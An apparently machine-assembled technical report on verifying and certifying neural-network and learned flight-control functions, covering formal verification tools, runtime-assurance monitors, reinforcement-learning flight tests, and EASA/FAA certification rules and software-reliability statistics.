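*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can often avoid most of these combinations. Engineers give it the network's equations, the input box and the opposite of the property they want to prove. For the two-neuron network, the solver would look for an airspeed and an angle of attack that make y greater than 3. If no such pair exists, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver returns a pair as a counterexample, which engineers can check by running the network.

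The solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear equations and inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent. It might begin with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1.5, which give y = 3.5, although no flight condition produces both values. It then repairs the inconsistencies, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when the repairs don't settle the question.

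*DeepSafe* describes the method as sound and complete, meaning it never approves a false property and always reaches an answer given enough time. This is true of the algorithm in exact arithmetic, but the software uses floating-point numbers for speed, so engineers should be wary of a proof whose margin is smaller than the possible rounding error.

*Reluplex* reports verifying networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. One property it checked was that the network should advise no turn when the intruding aircraft is far enough away.

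### How large a network can engineers verify?

The difficulty of a proof depends on the input box as well as the network's size, so there is no single size limit. If the box is so small that every neuron stays on or stays off across it, the network reduces to one linear formula and the proof is easy. Tools have proved properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, for small changes to a given picture. The same tools can fail on a much smaller network if the box covers a whole flight envelope.

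An annual competition compares neural-network verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams chose their settings before the final test sets became public. The next round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), again compared the tools' scalability and speed using settings from their developers. An engineer who knows the tools less well may get slower results on a new network.

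Aircraft calibrations are easier to check this way because they usually have few inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into eight ranges makes 32,768 boxes, and checking them at a hundredth of a second each would take about five and a half minutes. With nine inputs, as in a flush air-data system with nine ports, the same division makes 134 million boxes and would take over 15 days. Tools can save much of this time by splitting only the boxes whose bounds are still too loose.

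### Following the aircraft from step to step

Each turn changes the positions of the two aircraft and therefore the network's next inputs, so a proof about the network's output doesn't establish where the aircraft will go. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most research on these networks had examined only single outputs, even though the system exists to prevent collisions.

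Engineers use reachability analysis to study the closed loop. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's output over that set, calculate every state the aircraft could reach one time step later, and repeat. Loose bounds cause more trouble here than in a single proof because the looseness carries over from each step to the next.

For example, suppose the pitch-rate error starts between −1 and +1 degree per second, and at each step the controller applies a correction of minus half the error. The true error then halves at every step. A crude analysis that tracks only the range of each quantity adds an error of up to 1 to a correction of up to 0.5 and gets an error of up to 1.5. After ten steps it allows errors of up to 58 degrees per second, although the true error is at most 0.001. Better methods also track how the correction depends on the error, which takes more computation.

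Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before feeding it to the network, then worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could have led to them. If none of the collisions could be traced back to a permitted starting state, the rounded system was safe. When the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found cases in which the system without rounding also collided.

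The result shows that a network can satisfy many sensible properties, one output at a time, and still fail at its task. It applies to an early prototype in a simplified model of an encounter, so it doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the fault.

### What the proof takes for granted

The two-neuron proof depends on the 3 dB limit, which came from a calculated margin of 9 dB. If the real margin is 7 dB, the network can stay within its limit and still leave only 5 dB of margin.

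The proof also depends on the input box, which contains measured values. If a faulty vane reads 24 degrees at a true angle of 3, the input lies outside the box and the proof doesn't apply. If the airspeed reads 10 per cent low, the input may stay inside the box, where the proof still holds. But the 1/Q schedule will have used 1.8 dB of margin, and if the network then adds its permitted 3 dB, 4.2 dB remains.

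Engineers can widen the box to include more faults. But a wide box also includes combinations that can't occur, such as a speed and angle of attack that would together overload the wing. If the solver returns one of these as a counterexample, the engineers need a good argument for excluding it.

When a control loop feeds back angle of attack, engineers have to bound the slope of a learned angle-of-attack calibration as well as its error. Suppose the calibration is always within 0.5 degrees of the truth. Its error could still rise from −0.5 to +0.5 degrees while the true angle increases by one degree, so the reading would increase by two. This would double the loop's gain for small movements and use up a 6 dB gain margin. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each combination of on and off neurons, so engineers can bound it by similar methods.

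The proof must also cover the network that flies. If developers round its internal numbers after the proof to save memory, they have made a different network, which the proof doesn't cover.

### A monitor with a fallback

When engineers can't prove enough about a learned function before flight, they can limit the damage it does in flight. Runtime assurance surrounds the function with a monitor that checks for danger, a trusted fallback controller, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes a similar arrangement for aircraft. The case for safety then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

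The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to recover. Suppose the angle of attack must stay below 15 degrees, and the fallback can slow a rise by 20 degrees per second squared. If the angle is rising at r degrees per second when the fallback takes over, it will rise another r²/40 degrees before it stops. Suppose also that detection and switching take 0.1 seconds, during which the learned function may keep increasing the rate by 20 degrees per second squared. The table includes both effects.

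| Rate of rise when the monitor acts | Further rise before it stops | Latest safe switching angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees per second | 1.4 degrees | 13.6 degrees |
| 8 degrees per second | 3.4 degrees | 11.6 degrees |
| 12 degrees per second | 6.2 degrees | 8.8 degrees |

A fixed threshold of 14 degrees would trigger too late in all three cases, and one of 8.8 degrees would interrupt a lot of ordinary flying, so the rule should use the rate as well as the angle.

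Engineers need a reachability analysis of the fallback to find the safe switching points for a real aircraft. The fallback is simple, so it is easier to analyze than the learned function, but the analysis must still include actuator limits and faults. For instance, after the rudder actuator on the X-43A's booster stalled, it was probably too late to switch control laws. The monitor also needs reliable measurements. If it uses the same faulty vane as the learned function, it may miss a real danger or hand control to a fallback that relies on the same wrong measurements.

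False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At 100 checks per second, it makes 360,000 an hour. If each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in an hour is 30 per cent. Requiring three alarms in a row makes false ones rarer but adds 0.02 seconds of delay. In the middle row of the table, that delay lowers the latest safe switching angle from 11.6 to 11.2 degrees.

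Every false alarm temporarily removes the benefit of the learned function, and may jolt the aircraft or change its handling at a bad moment. A crew that has seen many false alarms may start to ignore the warning. If the learned function regains control as soon as each alarm clears, rapid switching can cause an oscillation. Engineers therefore usually require the aircraft to return well inside its limits before the learned function regains control.

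### Learning from nothing on a Citation II

People provided much of this protection when the DLR, with Delft University of Technology, flight-tested a self-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests.

The controller learned two things in flight. One was a local model of the aircraft:

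next change in motion = F × latest change in motion + G × change in control-surface position

The controller estimated F and G, the parameters of its model, by recursive least squares, which updates the estimates after each measurement and gives older data less and less weight. It also learned a cost function that predicted how much tracking error and control effort would follow from the current state. It used the model and the cost function to calculate the next movement of the elevator, or of the ailerons and rudder.

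Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) add in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* that the controller started with no model of the aircraft and that the team reset all the learned values after each trial. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the software moved the controls in a set pattern so that the controller could identify the aircraft's response. The software later added a small, regular oscillation to the commands to help the estimates settle.

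In November 2022, the controller twice learned a value of G with the wrong sign and then kept it fixed. Suppose that moving the elevator by −0.5 degrees raises the pitch rate by 1 degree per second, but the controller has learned that moving it by +0.5 degrees does. To correct an error of 1 degree per second, it moves the elevator the wrong way and doubles the error to 2, and the next correction doubles it again to 4. In the real trials, the controller also pushed in the wrong direction at first, and the aircraft entered what the team calls an off-nominal flight condition.

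Konatala and colleagues suspect that sensor noise caused the wrong signs, since the model updated 1,000 times a second. They had no accurate models of the aircraft's sensors, so the effect was difficult to test in simulation. They suggest updating the model less often, or penalising estimates with the wrong sign. An automatic monitor could also have rejected both estimates, because engineers know which way an elevator pitches the aircraft.

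### Checks around the learning controller

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 requirements. The team checked 11 of them, including tracking, repeatable results and stable learning over longer manoeuvres. The four it did not check were behaviour in turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot), recovery from an engine failure, and handling qualities.

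Because there is little theory on stability margins for such a controller, the team used a genetic algorithm to search for the variant of the aircraft with the poorest tracking. The algorithm varied the centre of gravity, the inertia and the aerodynamic coefficients, most of them by up to 10 per cent. The team then retuned the settings that govern learning against the worst variant. One of these settings, the weight on tracking error, had to vary with dynamic pressure to keep the tracking consistent, so even this controller used a small schedule.

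The team had planned to run the flight software in real time against a simulated aircraft but lacked a compatible model. Instead, they tested the software on the real aircraft on the ground and confirmed that the commands had the right signs. That test could not catch a sign error that the controller would learn in the air.

In flight, the controller handled pitch or roll, but not both at once, and followed commands generated by software instead of a pilot. A "watchdog" display compared the learned model's predictions with the measured motion so that engineers could intervene. As a fallback, the crew could take over with the aircraft's ordinary controls. This suits an experiment at a safe altitude, but it wouldn't be fast enough for every failure.

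Across three campaigns in 2022 and 2023, the controller met the team's criteria in 29 of 36 trials. In the first ten trials, the controller learned in stages and then kept what it had learned fixed, and five trials failed. In the other 26, the team let it learn continuously, and two failed. The team had also improved the test manoeuvres by then, so continuous learning may not explain all of the difference.

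The last six trials changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. The controller coped in all four trials that moved the landing gear down and up and the flaps to 15 degrees and back, but failed in both trials that extended the flaps to 40 degrees. In earlier trials, with the flaps already at 40 degrees when learning began, it had followed its commands with some oscillation.

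The flights show that a controller can learn to follow pitch-rate or roll-rate commands on a real business jet in under a minute. The tests covered only speeds of 91 to 106 metres per second, and none included a failed engine or a jammed control surface, the kinds of emergency that motivated the work.

### A fixed baseline with learning on top

A study of another business jet covered far more flight conditions, but only in simulation. In *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026) designed a pitch-rate controller for the Cessna Citation X. The design builds on a conventional controller with three fixed gains. Recursive least squares estimates a local model during flight, and a neural network with 30 neurons learns to correct the remaining error.

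The researchers tested the controller at 64 cruise conditions, from 1,500 to 12,200 metres and from 170 to 330 knots, without a gain schedule. The pitch rate settled in under two seconds at every condition, with an overshoot of 6 to 28 per cent. The controller also handled gusts, moderate turbulence and the loss of half the elevator's effectiveness.

The researchers tuned and tested the controller on the same 64 conditions, all with the same mass and centre of gravity. The results therefore lack an independent check, which loadings reserved for testing would provide. The researchers also compared the controller only with the fixed-gain controller, so the results don't show that learning does better than a well-designed gain schedule.

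The researchers report that the aircraft met Level 1, the best grade of flying qualities in the American military standard they used. Their table of requirements limits the frequency of the pitching motion to 2 radians per second, but the measured values were between 4.3 and 5.3. The limit is probably mislabelled, since 0.3 to 2 is the standard's range for damping, and the measured damping was within it.

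A higher learning rate and a stronger contribution from the network reduced the error in calm air but could make the controller diverge in gusts or turbulence, so the researchers had to choose a compromise.

They also describe stability as formally guaranteed by a Lyapunov argument. The argument requires the least-squares corrections to move the estimates towards the true values. Where that might not happen, they neglect the corresponding term on the grounds that the errors will vanish if the estimation works correctly. This assumes part of what the proof needs to establish. On the Citation II, a similar estimator twice settled on the wrong sign.

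The learned corrections are added to the fixed-gain controller's commands and nothing in the design switches them off, so that controller isn't a fallback in the runtime-assurance sense. Engineers could add a monitor that removes the corrections or limits their size. They would then have to clear the fixed-gain controller by itself at all 64 conditions, where it tracked less accurately than the full system.

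## What certification rules ask of learned parameters and learned functions

A learned value of K_ref can be approved through the same process as a hand-tuned one. Most of the new guidance concerns learned functions that stay fixed once on board. Neither the European nor the American aviation regulator plans to start by approving controllers that keep learning in flight, like those designed for the two Citations.

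### A gain in a data file

Manufacturers normally develop civil airborne software under DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard in Advisory Circular 20-115D, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in AMC 20-115D. Each piece of software gets a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually includes the control laws of a fly-by-wire airliner.

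Programmers can write a gain into the source code or keep it in a separate file that the program reads. DO-178C calls the contents of such a file a parameter data item, which is data that change the software's behavior without changing the executable code. A gain schedule with 20 airspeeds and 20 altitudes would be a parameter data item with 400 numbers. A calibration table can also be a parameter data item.

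The file has the same level as the software that uses it. Its requirements must define its structure, the attributes of each element (such as units and permitted range) and, where applicable, the element's value. Engineers check that nothing is missing or extra, that every value is correct and consistent with the others, and that their verification has covered every element. They may verify the file separately from the program only if the program handles every file that meets the definition and withstands files that don't.

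Suppose the hand-designed K_ref was 0.50 and the search raised it by 2 dB to 0.63, with a permitted range of 0.25 to 1.0. Checking the file would catch an empty entry, a misplaced decimal point or a value wrong by a factor of 57 because someone confused degrees with radians. But if the required value is 0.63 and it makes the real aircraft unstable, the file still passes, because engineers compare the number only with the requirement.

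System engineers working under ARP4754B, a guideline from SAE International, have to establish through clearance and flight test that 0.63 is the right value. They must also justify any requirement that doesn't follow directly from a higher one. The value of K_ref is such a requirement, since many gains would meet a 6 dB margin. An engineer who tuned the loop by hand can cite the elevator's effectiveness and the actuator's lag, which are much stronger reasons than the value having had the best score.

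### Qualifying the tool that found the gain

Tool qualification is formal evidence that a tool does what its specification says. DO-178C requires it when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard prescribes. DO-330 explains how to qualify the tool. The five qualification levels range from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

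| Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Level A software | Level C software |
|---|---|---|
| It puts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| It misses an error, and engineers have used its result to justify skipping other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It misses an error, but engineers have skipped nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose the optimiser proposes a gain of 0.63 and an engineer enters it as a requirement. The clearance team runs its own cases on that value, and the software team compares the file with the requirement. The optimiser then needs no qualification, because people have checked everything it produced. If it writes all 400 gains straight into the file and nobody checks them, a fault in the optimiser could put errors into the aircraft's software. For level A software, the team would have to qualify the optimiser to TQL-1, which takes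 roughly the same rigour as developing level A software.

A team might also use the optimiser's worst-case search to justify cancelling a Monte Carlo campaign. The second row of the table is the closest match, but the rule refers to processes in DO-178C, whereas clearance is part of system engineering. Under a strict reading, the rule may never apply to a tool that only proposes the value of a requirement.

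In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes a broader view, covering AI-based tools used by approved organisations. It says that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This approach fits the pitch-loop optimiser well, but the document is a discussion paper, not a rule. It also doesn't define full verification for a gain schedule that must work at every speed and altitude between the tested points.

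Qualifying the optimiser would not solve the main problems with learned gains. An optimiser specified to return the best-scoring gain set meets its specification even if that set's margin measured 6.6 dB by chance and is really 5 dB, or if the set scores well by violating a requirement that the score omits. The clearance simulator may need qualification more than the optimiser does, since an error it misses may go unnoticed until flight.

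### Why a network's numbers don't fit the same rules

A neural network's weights could also be stored in a file that changes the software's behaviour without changing the executable code. But engineers would have to check that each weight is correct, and no requirement specifies what any of them should be.

Engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests exercise, because unexercised code can indicate a missing test or an unwanted function. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage but show almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs.

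SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have studied these problems together since 2019. Their first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assessed whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it found traditional development assurance insufficient on its own. A later presentation by the two groups, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises how trained networks differ from conventional software. In conventional development, people write the requirements and design software that others can audit, with source code that can be traced back to those requirements. With a trained network, people can't directly understand the design or trace its details to a functional need.

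The gap depends partly on the network's size. An engineer can fully describe the two-neuron network from the previous section in a four-row table, but a network with thousands of internal numbers has no such description, so its developers need other evidence.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, works on new inputs and withstands disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues go through the objectives in EASA's concept papers, which set out what the agency expects until formal rules exist. Suppose a team wants approval for a larger version of the network that adds between 0 and 3 dB to the pitch-loop gain.

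The team first defines the conditions in which the network has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three central definitions: how people will use the system, its operational domain, and the operational design domain of the learned part. For the pitch network, the operational design domain might be 80 to 120 metres per second, angles of attack from 0 to 10 degrees, centres of gravity between 20 and 30 per cent of the chord, and no ice. The network doesn't measure loading or ice, but both belong in the definition because they change which gain is right.

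The team next sets requirements for complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and checks the data against them. For example, if the team divides airspeed into eight bands and angle of attack and centre of gravity into five each, there are 200 combinations. Ten thousand flight records could still leave many of these empty, because aircraft spend most of their time in a few ordinary conditions. The team keeps separate data for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test. It also records how it produced each version, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its source.

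The team trains the model on the ground and must identify the hardware and software it uses to do so. If it wants credit for the training process, for example by arguing that the process reliably produces safe models, it must also qualify that hardware and software. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed model that will fly. This is close to the DO-330 principle that a tool needs less evidence if people check its output thoroughly.

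The team then has to give a measurable bound on how well the model generalises, meaning how it performs on inputs it has not seen. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a frozen model tested on n independent cases:

true average error ≤ measured average error + R × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R is the range of possible errors, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose the network's output and the correct answer both lie between 0 and 3 dB, so R is 3. If the average error over 10,000 independent cases is 0.2 dB and δ is 0.001, the true average error is at most 0.26 dB. But if those cases came from only ten flights, with nearly identical errors within each flight, n is closer to 10 and the bound rises to about 2 dB. The bound applies only if service conditions match the test conditions. It limits the average error rather than the worst one, so the team would still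 need a proof over the whole input box, like the one for the two-neuron network.

Finally, the team moves the model from the training computers to the aircraft's processor and must show that the conversion, including any rounding of the internal numbers, hasn't degraded its behaviour. If the processor later changes, the team must reassess which evidence still holds.

EASA also expects developers to be able to explain the model's behaviour well enough to find faults, and to record data in service. It has not settled how applicants can meet every objective. EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to identify concrete methods, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis.

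Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only learned functions that contain no level A or B items and were trained offline by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. A team also can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The pitch network therefore couldn't set gains in an airliner's level A control law.

A gain-scheduling policy trained by reinforcement learning would fail the supervised-learning condition too, even if it stayed fixed in flight. Training a second network to copy the policy's outputs is supervised learning, but the team would then have to show that those outputs were correct, which is as hard as assuring the policy itself.

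### Drafts and dates

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned functions, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It adds a development process for machine learning between the existing system guidelines and the software and hardware standards. The first issue covers only fixed models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

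Publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the two groups were still aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information, the example applications and a study of reinforcement learning were listed for mid-2027.

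EASA is also writing rules in response to the European Union's AI Act, which applies to aviation through changes to the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

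| European document | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft in October 2026 | Publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published for comment on 10 November 2025 | Decision planned for 2027 |
| Second EASA proposal | Consultation planned for 2026 | Not among the recent work EASA listed in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

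EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives the planned dates for the two EASA proposals. The concept paper covers more than the rules do. Its proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An applicant could use the paper to see where EASA is heading, but not as a settled way to get a level A function approved.

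### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap keeps the existing safety processes wherever they work. For anything new, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper. Under the roadmap, initial approvals will cover only "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, last updated in July 2024, says that traditional design assurance can't be relied on for systems that keep improving in service.

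Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one project that followed this route. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function so that a bad recommendation would do little harm. The company described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can meet the existing requirements. The FAA did not exempt the network for being a small part of the software. Cofer works at Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The project is also weak evidence for certifying a network that moves the elevator, because here a pilot can reject bad advice.

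The FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the product that will fly. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. For the pitch network, sensitivity would include the slope of the output with respect to angle of attack, which affects the loop's gain.

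*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report covering work from 2021 to 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. This goes further than the FAA, which prefers to adapt existing ones.

### Do the new texts cover a design-time optimiser?

The draft standard centres on the "machine learning constituent", which SAE and EUROCAE define as one or more models plus the data processing needed to execute them. If an optimiser runs on an engineer's computer and only the resulting parameter value, K_ref = 0.63, goes into the aircraft, there is no model on board, so the optimiser falls outside the standard under that definition.

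EASA's position is less clear. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, an EASA representative, classes search and optimisation methods as a form of AI and regression as a form of machine learning. A Bayesian optimiser uses both, so it probably counts as AI. But Waller also shows trustworthy AI tools as separate work from the rulemaking task that produced NPA 2025-07. EASA's consultation page for the proposal refers to the safe use of AI in aviation but does not mention design-time optimisers. The most direct guidance is therefore the principle in EASA's conference paper that qualification depends on how fully people verify the tool's output.

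Waller's classification also shows how hard it is to separate learned parameters from learned functions. Engineers have long fitted airspeed corrections by regression, and loading the coefficients into an aircraft doesn't normally count as deploying AI. A calibration curve with four coefficients that an engineer can plot and check can fall under the rules for parameter data, but a network fitted to the same measurements probably needs learning assurance.

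Other industries are starting to write rules specifically for AI tools. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) notes that the draft of ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Aircraft manufacturers would not automatically have to follow the standard.

### Checking the number or assuring the search

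The published debate is mostly about learned functions on board, but the same disagreement arises over fixed numbers. One side argues that a gain of 0.63 has the same effect on the elevator whether a person or a program found it, so engineers should verify the number fully and ignore its origin. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a supporter of this approach to on-board functions: "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". The FAA's preference for evidence about the deployed product is consistent with this approach.

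Existing practice also supports this side. Engineers were using optimisers to tune helicopter control laws well before the current rules on AI. If regulators demanded assurance only when a program does the tuning, they would hold automated tuning to a stricter standard than hand tuning, even though the program logs its trials and an engineer may not always do so.

The other side replies that verification was never complete. A common target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take billions of failure-free hours. Software standards therefore rely on a disciplined development process as well as tests. On this view, clearance likewise relies on the understanding engineers gain from manual tuning. If a search replaces that work, the same clearance campaign provides less assurance, so the search itself needs assurance.

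Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, said in the talk *Taxonomy of Machine Learning and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that the technology reduces developers' need for engineering expertise and so lowers costs. That reduction is also a danger for those who want the search assured, because fewer people may be able to recognise a suspicious gain.

A team that wants to check only the number must show that its verification is full and independent. The search must not have used the clearance cases, and the criteria must include requirements that the score left out. The team also needs a proof or a physical argument to cover the conditions between tested points, and evidence that the model is accurate at the new gains.

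Supporters of assuring the search must show that examining it would catch faults that clearance would miss. Qualifying the optimiser wouldn't do this, because an optimiser can work exactly as specified and still return an overrated design. Examining the score, the constraints, the data and the number of trials is more promising, but supporters need evidence that it improves safety enough to justify the work. They could plant errors in a simulator, tune a controller on it, and give the result to two groups of reviewers, only one of which gets the record of the search. If both groups found the same errors, the case for assuring the search would be weak. Supporters would also have to explain why hand tuning shouldn't face the same scrutiny.

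For a single K_ref, the first side has the stronger argument. An engineer can plot the margin against the gain, compare it with the 1/Q rule and run fresh cases with modest effort. Verifying 400 gains that a program tuned together is much harder, especially if the program used the clearance cases to tune them. The clearance team would know that only if it had a record of the search.

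## The evidence needed before a learned result is flown

Even with a full record of the search, a clearance team can't show by testing alone that 400 learned gains are safe enough for an airliner. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running n hours without failure is e^(−λn). That chance is 5 per cent when λ is about 3/n, so n failure-free hours put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years.

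### How little a perfect test proves

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

They also looked at whether engineers could predict reliability by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

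Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a test with no failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ perfect hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. An observer who wants to expect a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have expected them almost as strongly before the test.

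A method's success on earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If all n of its projects have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good gain tables from one search tool, the eleventh would therefore still have a 1-in-12 chance of being bad.

Simulated hours cost much less than flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but engineers must then ask whether they can trust the simulator and the program that evaluates each run.

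Mechanical engineers can overload a part on the ground and infer that it will survive normal loads, because its behaviour changes smoothly with stress. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity, since an obscure combination of inputs can trigger a fault. The program that reads a gain table can have such faults, but in a well-understood control law the loop's stability changes smoothly with gain. A measured margin of 8 dB is therefore evidence about gains and conditions somewhat beyond those tested.

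### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a short test with earlier evidence. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the earlier evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that a failure probability is below 0.001. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops an early version. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for beliefs about several ranges of failure probability.

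In a simple case, the assessor has confidence p that the design has no dangerous flaw, and no opinion about the failure rate λ if it does have one. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

(p + (1 − p) × e^(−λ(T + t))) / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−λT))

The assessor then uses the λ that makes this chance smallest. Suppose p is 0.9 and the aircraft has flown 1,000 perfect hours. The worst λ for the next 1,000 hours is about 0.0007 per hour, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would seldom cause one in that time. At that λ, the chance of another 1,000 perfect hours is 97.4 per cent. The worst-case chance for the next 10,000 hours is 92.7 per cent, and it never falls below 90 per cent, however long the aircraft flies.

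Confidence that a design has no flaw is one answer to the problem of billion-hour tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure rate of one in a billion per hour gives a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a design has no flaw can also put the chance of any failure at no more than 10 per cent. But the two cases differ if something goes wrong, because every aircraft in the fleet would share a design flaw, which could then cause many failures.

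The method also depends heavily on its assumptions. Salako and Muhammad warn that failures may be correlated, and cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, adds that no single prior is the most cautious for every claim. A prior that is cautious about the average failure rate may be optimistic about the chance of a failure-free year.

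For learned gains, p is the hardest number to justify, because the team can't base it on what they would have learned from tuning by hand.

### Why aviation gives design errors no failure rate

Engineers can give an actuator a failure rate because its parts wear out at rates they can measure. Software doesn't wear out, but a design error is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults. They argue that no existing method could show that complex software met such a rate.

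DO-178C sets how rigorously software must be developed according to its level. It offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends probabilistic testing, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate.

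Littlewood and Strigini objected to the aviation approach because following good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable product. By 2011, some people were using Littlewood and Strigini's arguments to defend the approach, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. A team tuning a pitch loop can follow the standard without claiming a failure rate, and still calculate how little a few hundred flight hours add to the evidence.

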